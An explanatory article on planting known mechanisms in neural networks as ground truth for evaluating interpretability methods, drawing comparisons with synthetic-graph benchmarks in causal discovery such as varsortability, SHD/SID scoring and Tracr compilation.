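# Planted mechanisms in neural networks as ground truth for testing interpretability methods, and the limits of the comparison with causal discovery

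## What is a planted mechanism, and why would anyone plant one?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computation inside a neural network to work out how it produces its output. A planted mechanism is a computation that researchers put into a network so that they know beforehand what a correct interpretability method should find. To test a method, they apply it without using that knowledge, then compare its result with the mechanism they planted.

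Researchers plant mechanisms because nobody knows the true mechanism in a natural network, meaning one that learned its task by ordinary training with no mechanism imposed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and arithmetic already account for every aspect of its behaviour. But researchers still need an explanation that a person can follow and that is true of the network. Interpretability methods produce many candidate explanations, and planting a known mechanism helps researchers find out how far to trust them.

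### Networks as graphs

A neural network is made of many simple calculations that feed into one another. Researchers draw it as a computational graph, with a node for each unit that computes something and an edge for each connection that carries a value. Most of the work discussed here concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that researchers can choose a whole head or MLP, part of a head, or a single neuron as a node. They drew GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, as a graph with about 32,000 edges.

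A node's activation is the value it takes on a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode. Given the word "dog", for example, a model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). A feature is often a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern spread over many neurons, rather than a single neuron.

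A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that is said to carry out a given behaviour. The usual first example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again. The first head has already stored at the position of "urs" that the previous piece was "D". The second head matches the new "D" against that stored information and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

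### A worked example: XOR

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes.

XOR takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. One way to compute it is AND(OR(a,b), NAND(a,b)), where NAND gives 0 only when both bits are 1.

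| a | b | OR | NAND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These gates form a small structural causal model (SCM). An SCM consists of variables, a graph showing which variables cause which, and an equation for each variable. The equation usually includes a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. Here only a and b are random, and the gates are exact. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

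Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely. If an observer sees OR = 1, the input was one of the last three rows, and the output is 1 with probability 2/3. If an experimenter forces OR to 1, all four inputs remain equally likely and the output equals NAND, so it is 1 with probability 3/4.

An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input but sets one variable to the value it would have on a different input, called the source. For example, on the base input (0,0), the OR gate gives 0, the NAND gate gives 1, and the output is 0. On the source input (1,0), OR gives 1. If we run the model on (0,0) but set OR to 1, NAND stays at 1 and the output becomes 1.

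This fact about logic gates becomes a prediction about a particular network once somebody claims that the network implements them. The following network does, using three neurons that each output 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first hidden neuron outputs 1 when a + b exceeds 0.5, the second when a + b is below 1.5, and the output neuron when the two hidden values sum to more than 1.5. On (0,0) the hidden values are 0 and 1, which sum to 1, so the output is 0. Replacing the first hidden value with its value on (1,0), which is 1, raises the sum to 2 and changes the output to 1, as predicted.

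With (1,0) as the source, the network could output 1 just by copying the source's answer. Using (1,1) as the source rules this out. The base and source then each give 0 on their own, but the gates give 1 for the mixture, and so does the network.

In this exercise the gates are the high-level causal model, the small readable program that the network is said to implement. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the model and the matching interventions on the network give matching results. A common measure of this is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the two give the same output. Four base inputs and four source inputs give 16 interventions on the OR gate, and the hand-built network's output matches the high-level model's on all 16.

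Now take a second network, in which one hidden neuron fires only on (1,0), the other fires only on (0,1), and the output neuron fires if either does. It also computes XOR perfectly, and no test of inputs and outputs could separate it from the first. But if somebody claims that its first hidden neuron is the OR gate, the claim holds on only 10 of the 16 interventions. *The price of knowing how a network computes* is a fair name for the general predicament, and the 2026 paper of that title draws the same conclusion: behaviour alone cannot decide between implementations, though another recording or intervention can. (A network that learns XOR by training may be less obliging, and fit many high-level models at once.)

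Ablation, the blunter and more common intervention, means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input to see what changes. In the first XOR network, setting either the OR neuron or the NAND neuron to zero makes the output 0 on every input. This shows that both neurons matter, but not that they do different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role, meaning that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does.

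The choice of replacement value also matters, even in a network of three neurons whose wiring is fully known. Replacing the OR neuron's output with its average of 0.75 leaves the network correct on three of the four inputs, compared with two when the replacement is zero. The network then fails only on (0,0), whereas replacing the NAND neuron's output with its average makes it fail only on (1,1). Using the average therefore distinguishes the two neurons, which using zero does not.

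### The validation problem

There is no gate-level wiring diagram of GPT-2 small, so a researcher who proposes a circuit for it can check the proposal only against more evidence from the same network. The standard check measures circuit faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and seeing how well the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) observes that evaluating this check would require testing whether it separates true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits of the networks people care about are unknown.

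Faithfulness scores can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by their faithfulness scores and by how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer on fresh prompts. Among circuits returned by four discovery algorithms on four language-model tasks, the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on fresh prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. This happens partly because ablating the rest of the model gives the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive, and a circuit can score well by coping with those inputs. The fresh-prompt test also measures behaviour under ablation, so the result shows that the faithfulness score is unreliable but doesn't identify which circuit is the real mechanism.

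The other way to check a method is to compare its output with a circuit that people have found by hand. The best-known candidate is the circuit in Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

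Wang and colleagues tested their circuit carefully, but the evidence for it is uneven. They measured the logit difference, the margin by which the network favours the right name over the wrong one. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of the margin remained. But a circuit can pass that test and still be incomplete. If a network ran two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needed only one of them, either would pass by itself. The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the most damaging removals found sets that made the two margins differ by as much as 87% of the original (the same figure, by coincidence).

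They also knocked out all the name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5% because other heads that do not normally do this job took it over. They say they do not understand several of the components. The IOI circuit is still a hypothesis about GPT-2 small, though a good one.

The IOI circuit has nonetheless been used as an answer key. Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by pruning edges whose removal barely changes the output. They graded it partly by whether it returned the edges of circuits from earlier studies, including IOI. They called their metrics imperfect, which is fair, since a real connection that the algorithm finds but the human analysts missed counts as an error.

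Human labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuit components and compared its explanations with published ones. One disagreement concerned a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The published label looks doubtful, and grading against it would penalise the better description. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses. If so, the system may have matched the published explanation without analysing the circuit.

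The circuit that researchers find in a model can depend on how they design their experiments. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that different heads can appear necessary for the IOI task depending on whether the comparison sentence swaps the two names or alters the template. We can't tell from the model's behaviour alone which comparison reveals the mechanism.

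### Planting as a remedy

The proposed solution is to build networks whose mechanisms are known before the experiment starts. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) set the standard form of this approach. Because the programs that transformers learn are unknown, it introduced a compiler that turns a program chosen by the researcher into transformer weights. Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to match a chosen circuit under interchange interventions.

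Planting mechanisms follows a practice from causal discovery, the field that infers from data which variables cause which. Its researchers have long faced the same difficulty, because the true causal graph of an economy or a cell is rarely available. So they write down a structural causal model (SCM), generate data from it, give an algorithm only the data, and count how many edges of the hidden graph it recovers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, describes circuit discovery in nearly the same terms, as inferring the graph of interactions among components from their activations under various inputs and ablations.

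Planting also lets a circuit serve as ground truth even if it is doubtful that a natural network uses it. Gupta and colleagues' collection includes a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, that they trained to implement a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate-token step, an inhibition step and a name mover. Provided the training worked, this circuit is the correct answer for grading a method on that transformer because they imposed it, whether or not GPT-2 small works the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question whether a natural network has an objectively correct answer of this sort.

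### Circuits, features and behaviours

"Planted" covers three rather different situations, and what a test can establish depends on which of them applies.

In the most demanding case, researchers plant a full internal circuit. They know which components take part, what each computes and how values pass between them, as with the XOR gates. They can then check a method's results edge by edge. In principle they can also check descriptions of what each component does, though this is rarer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for such descriptions, on the grounds that existing collections of planted circuits test only whether a method locates the right parts.

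Researchers can also plant features. One of Lindner and colleagues' compiled programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Twelve of the network's 14 activation dimensions encode the input, and the other two hold the program's variables: whether the current token is "x", and the running fraction. The team then compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions, so that variables had to share dimensions, as features are thought to do in natural networks. The variables are still known, so a method for finding features should recover them.

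Here the compiled program also supplies a circuit, but a test can have a key for features without one for circuits. Somebody could build artificial activations by adding up known directions, with no computation behind them, and have a perfect key for features and none for circuits. A test can also have a key for circuits and none for features. Gupta and colleagues left feature-finding methods out of their comparison because each of their networks performs a single task and has too few features for their directions to overlap.

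In the third case, researchers plant only a behaviour or a rule. They train a language model to show a chosen quirk and call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. They know what the model does because they trained it to do that, but they don't know how, because they didn't control which internal arrangement training would produce. They can therefore check a report that the model has a particular habit, but not a diagram of the circuit behind it.

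Models with similar planted behaviour can differ in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies 61 models with quirks from three families, produced by seven training methods and matched for how strongly the quirk shows. How interpretable the models were still depended heavily on the training method.

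## How does causal discovery test its methods on known graphs?

Causal discovery researchers test their methods on data from SCMs they wrote themselves. These models resemble the XOR gates but usually have continuous variables and noise at every step. The graph of such a model is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

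### The standard procedure

*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually generate the data. The settings in this list come from *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021), which copied common practice to criticise it.

1. Draw a random graph. The simplest recipe includes each possible arrow with the same fixed probability. Another favours variables that already have many connections, which produces a few hubs. Reisach and colleagues drew graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with two or four arrows per variable.
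2. Draw the weights and the noise. In the common linear version, each variable equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some random noise of its own. The weights lay between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign, and the noise usually had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.
3. Generate the data, computing each variable after its causes. Each dataset had 1,000 rows.
4. Give the method the data but not the graph.
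5. Compare the graph that the method returns with the true one.

Generating synthetic data from a known graph lets researchers know the correct answer for certain, produce as much data as they want, and control details such as the graph's density. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024 and found that a fifth used only synthetic data.

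### Scoring an answer

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the method's graph into the true graph. Another score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows the method found), so a perfect answer scores 1.

The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a proposed graph leads to a wrong prediction of how setting the first variable would change the second. Researchers make each prediction by adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the proposed graph.

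Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, and two methods each get one arrow wrong. One adds an arrow from A to C, and the other reverses the arrow from A to B.

| Answer | SHD | F1 | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C, plus A → C | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A ← B → C | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The needless arrow only leads to an unnecessary but harmless adjustment for A. The reversed arrow makes three of the six predictions wrong. It implies that setting A would not change B or C, and that setting B would change A.

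SHD can also give a good score to a method that proposes almost no arrows. If the true graph has five arrows, an empty answer scores 5, while an answer with all five true arrows and six false ones scores a worse 6. Brouillard and colleagues would prefer researchers to test directly whether a method predicts the effects of new interventions, since that is what most users want to know. Only about 9% of the studies with simulated data did so.

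### Markov equivalence

If the true graph is A → B → C, the answer A ← B → C is wrong, but no amount of passive observation could refute it. In both graphs, A and C are correlated and become independent once we know B. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) uses these three variables to explain Markov equivalence. The reversed chain A ← B ← C implies the same conditional independences, so all three graphs belong to one Markov equivalence class.

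The graph A → B ← C is not in the class, because A and C are independent but become dependent once we know B. For example, if A and C are two dice rolls and B is their total, knowing that the total is 7 lets us work out one roll from the other. Observational data can therefore identify this pattern, which researchers call a collider or v-structure.

For this reason researchers often judge an answer only up to its equivalence class. They replace the true graph and the answer with graphs that represent their classes, using a plain line wherever an arrow's direction varies within the class, then compare the two. By this standard A ← B → C is a perfect answer to the example above. Some tests are more lenient. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) counted every plain line in an answer as an arrow in the correct direction.

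Interventions can settle causal questions that observation leaves open. If an experimenter sets the value of B and A does not change, B does not cause A. Brouillard and colleagues note that intervening separately on every variable but one is always enough to identify the whole graph, and that fewer interventions usually suffice.

Extra assumptions about the data can also make the causal graph identifiable. The graph of a linear model can be identified from observation alone if the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), or if it is Gaussian with the same variance for every variable. This is generally not guaranteed if the noise is Gaussian with unequal and unknown variances.

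### The assumptions behind recovery

Even recovering the equivalence class depends on assumptions that connect the graph to the data. One is the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of all the variables it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once we know its direct causes. Without this condition, a missing arrow would not imply any independence in the data.

The faithfulness condition is the converse: every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. (It is unrelated to circuit faithfulness.) Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give an example that breaks it:

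- Z = X + noise
- W = Z + noise
- Y = 2X − 2W + noise

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through Z and W. The two effects cancel, so X and Y are independent even though X causes Y. The PC algorithm, a classic causal discovery method, starts by connecting every pair of variables, then deletes a connection whenever it finds the pair independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. It therefore wrongly deletes the connection between X and Y.

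Most methods also assume no hidden common causes, a condition called causal sufficiency. If an unmeasured variable affects both Y and Z, a method that makes this assumption will connect Y and Z directly.

Averin and colleagues add that the statistical test results must be correct, which they consider the most fragile requirement in practice. Faltenbacher and colleagues simulated a chain X → Y → Z with both weights at 0.2, so that X affects Z with a strength of only 0.04. Even with 10,000 samples, the test usually failed to detect that X and Z were dependent. The PC algorithm's test results then support the collider X → Y ← Z instead of the chain, and none of them contradict that reading.

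In a standard simulation, the first three assumptions hold because the researchers built them in. For example, exact cancellation is very unlikely when they draw the weights independently at random. The assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in real systems, including neural networks.

### Varsortability

Simulated data can also contain unintended clues to the true graph. The best-known case is that of NOTEARS, a method from 2018, and its relative GOLEM, from 2020. Earlier algorithms searched through graphs one at a time. NOTEARS instead adjusts all the possible weights together to reduce its squared prediction error, while requiring a smooth function of the weights to equal zero, which happens only when the graph has no cycles. Both methods came very close to the true graph on simulated data, even where the theory gave no reason to expect it.

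Reisach and colleagues traced much of this success to the variances of the variables. Suppose A causes B with weight w, and B has no other causes. Then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise in B).

If the weight w is larger than 1 in absolute value, B must vary more than A. Weights drawn from the usual range meet this condition two-thirds of the time, and when they don't, the noise in B often still gives it the larger variance. If A has no causes of its own, B has the larger variance with probability above 0.93. Further down the graph, each variable's variance includes contributions from all its ancestors, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect.

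They called their measure of this pattern varsortability. It is the share of directed paths that start at a variable with lower variance than the one they end at, with ties counting as half. In their three-variable example the variances of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3. With arrows A → B, B → C and A → C, there are four directed paths:

| Path | Variance at start and end | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2, 1 | 0 |
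| B → C | 1, 3 | 1 |
| A → C | 2, 3 | 1 |
| A → B → C | 2, 3 | 1 |

The varsortability is 3/4. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance puts every cause before its effects, and 0.5 means that variance doesn't indicate causal order. The average was above 0.94 in the linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

To test how much this clue helped, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple baseline, sortnregress. It sorts the variables from lowest variance to highest, then predicts each one from all those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It draws an arrow for each remaining coefficient. In their simulations, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

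NOTEARS minimises squared error, which has an effect similar to sorting the variables by variance. If two variables A and B have correlation r, a model with the arrow A → B leaves unexplained all of A's variance and a share 1 − r² of B's. A model with the arrow B → A leaves unexplained all of B's variance and the same share of A's. The first total is smaller exactly when A has the lower variance, so the better-fitting arrow always points at the variable with the higher variance. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and can reverse the arrow.

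The obvious check is to standardise the data, rescaling every variable to mean 0 and variance 1. This leaves the causal graph unchanged and sets varsortability to exactly 0.5. After standardisation, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse, while the version of GOLEM that allows unequal variances improved. An analysis of the methods' first optimisation steps had predicted both results, which gives the explanation some support. But on standardised data no version of GOLEM recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class.

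Yi and colleagues later put numbers on the collapse, using linear graphs of ten variables. Lower is better throughout this table.

| Method | SHD, raw data | SHD, standardised | SID, raw data | SID, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 64.4 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 30.7 | 8.4 | 54.5 |
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Random baseline | 25.6 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

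On standardised data, NOTEARS and GOLEM predict the effects of interventions about as badly as the random baseline. They still beat it on structural Hamming distance (SHD), but perhaps only because they propose fewer arrows. PC uses independence tests that don't depend on scale, so standardising the data doesn't change its scores.

NOTEARS's raw scores are better than the 2021 result might suggest. Sorting by variance comes close to NOTEARS on SID, which mostly depends on getting the causal order right, but makes many more mistakes about individual arrows. Yi and colleagues also gave every variable the same noise variance, and in that setting minimising squared error provably finds the true graph if there is enough data. The NOTEARS approach is therefore legitimate when the user knows the data are on their original scale, but users seldom know this about real measurements.

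Standardising the variables doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In a four-variable chain where every weight is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Standardising doesn't change these correlations, which grow in the causal direction because each variable's own noise makes up a shrinking share of its variance. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern can tell a chain from its reverse more often than chance, although the two are Markov equivalent.

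On a well-known set of protein measurements, Reisach and colleagues found an average varsortability of only 0.57, and NOTEARS and GOLEM showed no consistent advantage. Exploiting the patterns in simulated data would be sensible if real data had the same patterns.

### Real and physical benchmarks

Those measurements come from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who recorded the levels of 11 proteins and other molecules in thousands of individual immune cells, including cells they had treated to block or stimulate particular molecules. The data come with a "consensus" network that the researchers assembled from the biological literature, but nobody can be sure that this network is right. Brouillard and colleagues (Sachs among them) point out that the graph treated as true differs from study to study and often leaves out feedback loops. They also say that the dataset does little to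 separate good methods from bad ones, since the best scores have plateaued at a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of about 12. Even so, 35% of the papers they reviewed that used real data used no other real dataset.

ALARM, a 37-variable model for monitoring hospital patients, is one of the classic networks in the bnlearn repository, a standard collection for testing causal discovery methods. Researchers generate the data from the model instead of collecting it from patients, so they know the graph for certain. But data generated this way also obey all the usual assumptions, so a test on ALARM is closer to an ordinary simulation than its recognisable medical variables suggest.

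The Causal Chambers come closer to providing both real data and a known answer. Juan Gamella and colleagues built two computer-controlled devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, and established by experiment which variables affect which. Researchers can intervene on the devices as often as they like, but two laboratory devices can't represent the range of systems that scientists study. According to Faltenbacher and colleagues, Gamella's team found that several causal discovery algorithms performed poorly on them.

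Brouillard and colleagues describe another physical benchmark, based on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor with 3,510 transistors. Its wiring is fully known, but researchers could not get the causal graph from the wiring alone. They had to disturb the transistors one at a time in a simulator of the chip to find out which ones affected which.

### CausalArena

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover a wider range of models by using several kinds of generator. It tested 18 methods on 1,200 structural causal models from three families. A program generated 1,000 synthetic models with varied graph shapes, equations and kinds of noise. Another 100 "semantic" models describe practical situations, such as a day of wildfire smoke when an official monitor reading can trigger an alert and a portable filter changes the indoor air. The last 100 are built around scientific formulas, such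 as the one for correcting a barometer reading to sea level.

The table gives average F1 scores for some of the methods when given only observational data. The control predicts each variable from those before it in a random order.

| Method | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
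| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause ranks first in every family, but the rankings below it shift a lot. AVICI is thirteenth of the 18 on the synthetic models and fifth on the formula models. CauScale is well ahead of the control on the synthetic models and level with it on the other two families. NOTEARS never beats the control on F1, though it does much better on SHD (104 against 218 on the synthetic models).

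Li and colleagues then tried the methods on 13 real datasets, including the Sachs data and the Causal Chambers. FoundCause, which had been the best method on all three simulated families, fell to an average of 0.21, while CDFM, another of the 18, led with 0.39. These averages are rough, because a few datasets dominate them and some of the published graphs may be wrong.

FoundCause, TabCausal, CauScale, AVICI and CDFM are newer methods pretrained on large collections of mostly simulated systems. Unlike NOTEARS and PC, they may do well on a test because their training included the same kinds of graphs and equations, or even the test models themselves if those were already public. Li and colleagues have therefore released only half of their models so far and plan to add new ones over time.

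They also checked the current results for signs of overlap. For each pretrained method, they separated the kinds of graph, equation and noise that its documentation lists as training material from the rest, and compared the method's lead over four conventional search algorithms on the two sets. FoundCause's lead was the same on both. AVICI's lead dropped the most on unlisted material, by 6 percentage points, and the order of the top methods did not change.

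This is mildly reassuring. But the check relies on what developers wrote down about their training data, and it compares categories within a single synthetic collection. FoundCause passed it and still did badly on the real datasets. (Li and colleagues also developed TabCausal, which usually comes near the top, so independent tests of that method would be useful.)

### Lessons for planted benchmarks

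Anyone who plants a mechanism to test a method chooses a generator and takes on the same risks. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) show how easily a known problem comes back. They built a new generator for time series, and their best method reached an F1 of 0.99 on its linear data. After reviewers raised questions, they measured the varsortability, which averaged 0.93, and sorting by variance also scored 0.93.

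After Ferdous and Gani standardised the data, the best method's score fell to 0.82, while the same regression with a random order scored 0.79. Even a random order does well because the order of events in a time series already determines the direction of many arrows. Without these two trivial baselines, nobody could have told from the scores how much of the task was easy. The toolkit now includes both by default.

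Standardising the data is one example of a general check for artefacts. A researcher who suspects that a method is using an accidental feature of the data can remove that feature, leave the true graph unchanged, and see whether the score drops. But somebody has to suspect the right feature first. In the Causality 4 Climate competition, for example, the size of ordinary regression coefficients happened to indicate which causal links existed, and simple regression on the raw data beat the specialised algorithms. Ferdous and Gani expect that their own generator has artefacts they have not found. Planted networks could also have artefacts, and these need not involve variance.

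Varying the generator gives some protection against unforeseen artefacts. It also addresses Brouillard and colleagues' complaint that many researchers test a method on data from exactly the kind of model it assumes. Yi and colleagues instead broke eight common assumptions one at a time. NOTEARS and its relatives remained competitive under seven of these violations, including hidden common causes and measurement error. In the linear tests, they fell behind PC on both SHD and SID only when the scale of the data changed, so a benchmark that never rescaled its data would have missed their main weakness.

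## How is a known mechanism put into a network?

Researchers plant mechanisms in four main ways. They can compute a network's weights from a program, train a network to match a causal model, fine-tune a rule into a language model, or build structure into the training data and let the network learn from it. They know less about the finished network when they leave more of it to training.

| Route | What researchers choose | Smallest thing with a known role |
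|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Every weight | A single neuron or activation dimension |
| Training to match a causal model | Which component carries each variable | An attention head or MLP, sometimes a whole layer |
| Fine-tuning a rule | The rule | A field of the input |
| Structured data | The variables that generate the data | A variable in the data |

### Compiling a program

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced it in 2021. Each RASP variable is a sequence with one value for every position in the text. An elementwise operation, which changes each value on its own, corresponds to an MLP. An attention head corresponds to a pair of operations, "select" and "aggregate". "Select" marks which positions each position may read, and "aggregate"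 averages the values there.

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns such programs into transformer weights. Their program for the running fraction of "x" tokens has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
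| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that prevs selects | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph, with a node for each operation. It then works out which values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and text length are limited. Next, it translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block and assigns the blocks to layers, placing each block after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running store of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices.

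The first line of the program becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. It reads the dimensions that encode the token and writes a 1 into the is_x dimension if the token is "x". The other two lines become a single attention head. The second line determines where the head attends, and the third determines what it copies from there.

At position 3, the head gives positions 1 to 3 a score of 1 and position 4 a score of 0. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. The head then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Position 4 ends up with a weight e^100 times smaller than the others, so positions 1 to 3 each get almost exactly 1/3. The head averages their is_x values (1, 0 and 0) and writes 1/3 into the frac_prevs dimension. (Softmax has to put its weight somewhere even when a program selects no positions, so every text also starts with a special token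 for the head to fall back on.)

The compiled network has four layers because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention layers with MLPs, starting with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, so a circuit discovery method should return only the first MLP and the second attention layer.

A single operation can require more than one component. Lindner and colleagues' program for sorting numbers counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which Tracr implements with a head and an MLP. If w tokens are smaller, the head attends equally to them and to the special first token, but copies a value only from the first token, so it outputs 1/(1 + w). The MLP then computes w from this output.

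Compilation gives researchers the most detailed ground truth of any route, since they know what every weight is for. But RASP can express only some kinds of computation. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in language models often make a word somewhat more or less likely, whereas a RASP program returns a definite answer. Programmers also have to rewrite some instructions, such as "attend to positions that meet condition A or condition B", before Tracr can compile them. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After multiplication by 100, the head would ignore positions that scored 1 in favor of those that scored 2.

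The answer key can also stop being valid if researchers train the network after compiling it. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer dimensions by training a single compression matrix while freezing all the other weights. They penalised differences from the original network in both the final output and the output of each layer. The running-fraction network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting worse at its task. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. It seems to have stored the position a token should move to as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position.

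### Newer compilers and injected programs

RASP programs are hard to write, and researchers now often have language models write them. Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer made the TracrBench collection this way, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it has 121 programs. Among other compilers, the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) lists ALTA, a later language and compiler that extends what Tracr can do.

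Some recent compilers add a mechanism to an existing language model. Qwenputer, for example, puts a working 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba. A related project, QwenPU, runs a small story-writing model as a program on such a processor, but each character of the story takes about 25,000 steps of the host model.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, cut this to one step per character by compiling a story generator directly into 40 extra layers of a smaller Qwen model. They first trained the generator with neurons that are either on or off. Each neuron adds up whole numbers to get a sum z and fires if z reaches a threshold θ. Two ordinary neurons in the host can reproduce this exactly:

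fires = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ),

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If the threshold is 3, a sum of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a sum of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1.

Chawla and Dhiman wanted to package two models as one, not to test interpretability methods. Their network would be an odd test case because they know where the host carries out each of the story generator's operations, but nobody knows what those operations mean, since the generator learned to write from 50 million characters of stories.

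Language models can also write network weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received a game's description and source code and returned the weights of a network that plays the game. The models seem to have worked out a strategy and then translated it into on/off units. One of the networks uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and six of its 32 first-layer units. The models' design notes describe what the units should compute, but researchers would have to check the notes against the weights before using them as ground truth.

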